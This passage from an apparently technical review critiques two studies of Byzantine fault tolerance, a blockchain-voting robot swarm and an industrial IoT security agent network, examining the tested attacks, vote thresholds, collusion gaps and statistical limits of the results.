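Physical robots provide stronger evidence on some of these points. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 12 small wheeled robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. The arena had one red, one green and one blue landmark, and a tag readable from about 10 centimetres showed that only the red one was "valuable". Each robot measured colours with a cheap camera and exchanged reports with others within about 15 centimetres. The robots kept the reports on a shared blockchain.

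Every report includes a deposit of reputation tokens. Once the deposits for a proposed colour reach a two-thirds threshold, the robots accept or reject the colour by a majority weighted by the deposits. Robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the winners. The winners also receive new tokens, which reduces the influence of robots that didn't take part.

Pacheco and colleagues tested four attacks, with one to four attackers at a time:

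- In the safety attack, they report the green and blue landmarks as valuable and the red one as worthless.
- In the liveness attack, they don't vote.
- In the combined attack, they promote the wrong landmarks and don't vote on the red one.
- In the physical attack, they block other robots' view and shine blue lights to confuse their cameras.

In 200 trials lasting about 22.5 hours, the robots never accepted a false proposal. With fewer than four attackers, the error stayed below 20 units. If each colour channel runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, black and white are about 442 units apart. A plain average of all reports did much worse when attackers reported the wrong landmarks. But the error is measured from the honest robots' average reading, so it would not reveal a colour bias that all their cameras shared.

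One or two attackers lengthened the time to agreement by less than 50%, but three or four lengthened it sharply. In the physical attack, they could form a wall of robots in front of the red landmark, and no voting rule prevents this.

Pacheco and colleagues write that a swarm of 12 tolerates four faulty robots and a swarm of 48 tolerates 16. The classical bound gives 3 and 15, because strictly fewer than one third of the members can be faulty.

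Their description of the threshold shows why the difference matters. The text requires deposits of more than two thirds, while the published algorithm accepts exactly two thirds. If all 12 robots hold equal numbers of tokens, the first version needs nine reports and the second needs eight:

| Reports needed | If four attackers stay silent | If four attackers report falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The eight correct robots can decide | Four false reports can tie with four correct ones |
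| 9 | The eight correct robots are stuck | Correct reports win by at least five to four |

Neither version handles both attacks when there are four attackers. Both versions do when there are three, because nine correct robots remain and the attackers cannot supply half of eight reports. The trials with four silent attackers ended in agreement, which suggests that the robots used the eight-report version. In that version, one honest robot that misreads a colour can turn a tie into a wrong decision.

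Pacheco and colleagues ran 400 longer simulations, all with four attackers, and in five of them the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. They left these five runs out of their plots because an additional fault takes the swarm beyond the limit it was designed for. But cameras misread colours and robots get stuck even when nobody attacks, so a swarm that fails after one such fault doesn't tolerate four attackers in practice.

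The physical trials produced no wrong decisions, which is consistent with the simulated failure rate of 5 in 400, or 1.25%. Only 40 of the 200 physical trials had four attackers. By a rule of thumb that Goujon also uses, zero failures in N trials rule out only failure rates above about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 40 trials, that limit is 7.5%, well above the simulated rate.

In the simulations that stayed correct, the reputation system cut the average time to reach an agreement from 6 to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements, and the number of reports from 22 to 13. But once robots carry different weights, the first check has to count tokens as well as robots. Pacheco and colleagues point out that a malicious robot could earn reputation by copying the readings of trusted robots, then use the extra weight in a later attack.

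The experiments are good evidence that false reports, silence and obstruction rarely defeat this swarm when fewer than a third of its members attack. But none of the four attacks involved sending contradictory messages to different robots, so the experiments don't test whether attackers could make the robots' copies of the blockchain disagree, which is the most important danger at the mine.

### Why random votes do not test the bound

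In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (January 2026), a study of factory networks, Singh, Roy and Agrawal placed an agent on each of 25 small computers. Together the agents watched 2,000 emulated devices, such as cameras and machine controllers, and voted on whether to cut off any that seemed to be under attack. The study reported over 95% accuracy with 30% of the agents compromised, which seems to confirm the one-third limit.

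An agent that notices a threat asks the others to score it from 0 to 1. It averages the scores, giving more weight to agents that are nearby or have been accurate before. If the average exceeds 0.75 and at least ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉ agents have replied, the group quarantines the device. With n = 25 and f = 8, it needs at least 17 replies.

The formula is correct, but the number is a count of replies, whatever their content. The quorum-intersection argument requires 17 agents to have signed the same vote. The agent that raised the alarm also counts the replies and announces the result. Unless its announcement includes signed votes that the others can check, a compromised agent could announce a quarantine that nobody supported.

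| Compromised agents | Accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 95.4% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 9.5% |

The compromised agents in this test voted at random, so their votes partly cancelled out. If all 25 agents have equal weight and eight give random scores averaging about 0.5, the group can still quarantine a device when the 17 correct agents give it an average score above about 0.87. If the eight instead agree to answer 0, the group cannot quarantine anything, because the average is at most 17/25 = 0.68 even when every correct agent is certain of the threat. The design is supposed to tolerate eight compromised agents, but seven that collude could protect an attacker's device, since the highest possible average would then be 18/25 = 0.72, which is also below the threshold.

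The weights would reduce the influence of agents that often vote wrongly. But colluding agents could vote honestly until they attack, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers may do more damage than random voters.

The test also measured accuracy, the share of threats and harmless events that the group classified correctly, while the bound concerns whether compromised agents can make correct ones reach conflicting decisions. An agent that votes at random doesn't try to split the group, so the test could not have revealed a split at 30% or at 40%. Accuracy could show the same faster decline after 30% in any vote with more and more random answers, and the bound doesn't predict a particular accuracy on either side of one third. Singh and colleagues nevertheless treat the decline as support for the theoretical limit.

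The network tests raise similar doubts. Singh and colleagues added delays of up to 100 milliseconds and dropped up to 5% of packets. With a 50-millisecond delay and 2% loss, they report an average response time of 4.2 milliseconds. A vote can't come back in 4.2 milliseconds if the request for it takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, so most of these responses probably didn't wait for votes over the delayed links.

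If the network splits, the agents protect their own devices without a vote. Accuracy without voting was 88.7%, about ten points lower than with it. Acting without a vote is still reasonable here because a quarantine only changes firewall rules, which an operator can reverse. However, a robot arm that loses its controller mid-movement needs its own safe halt.
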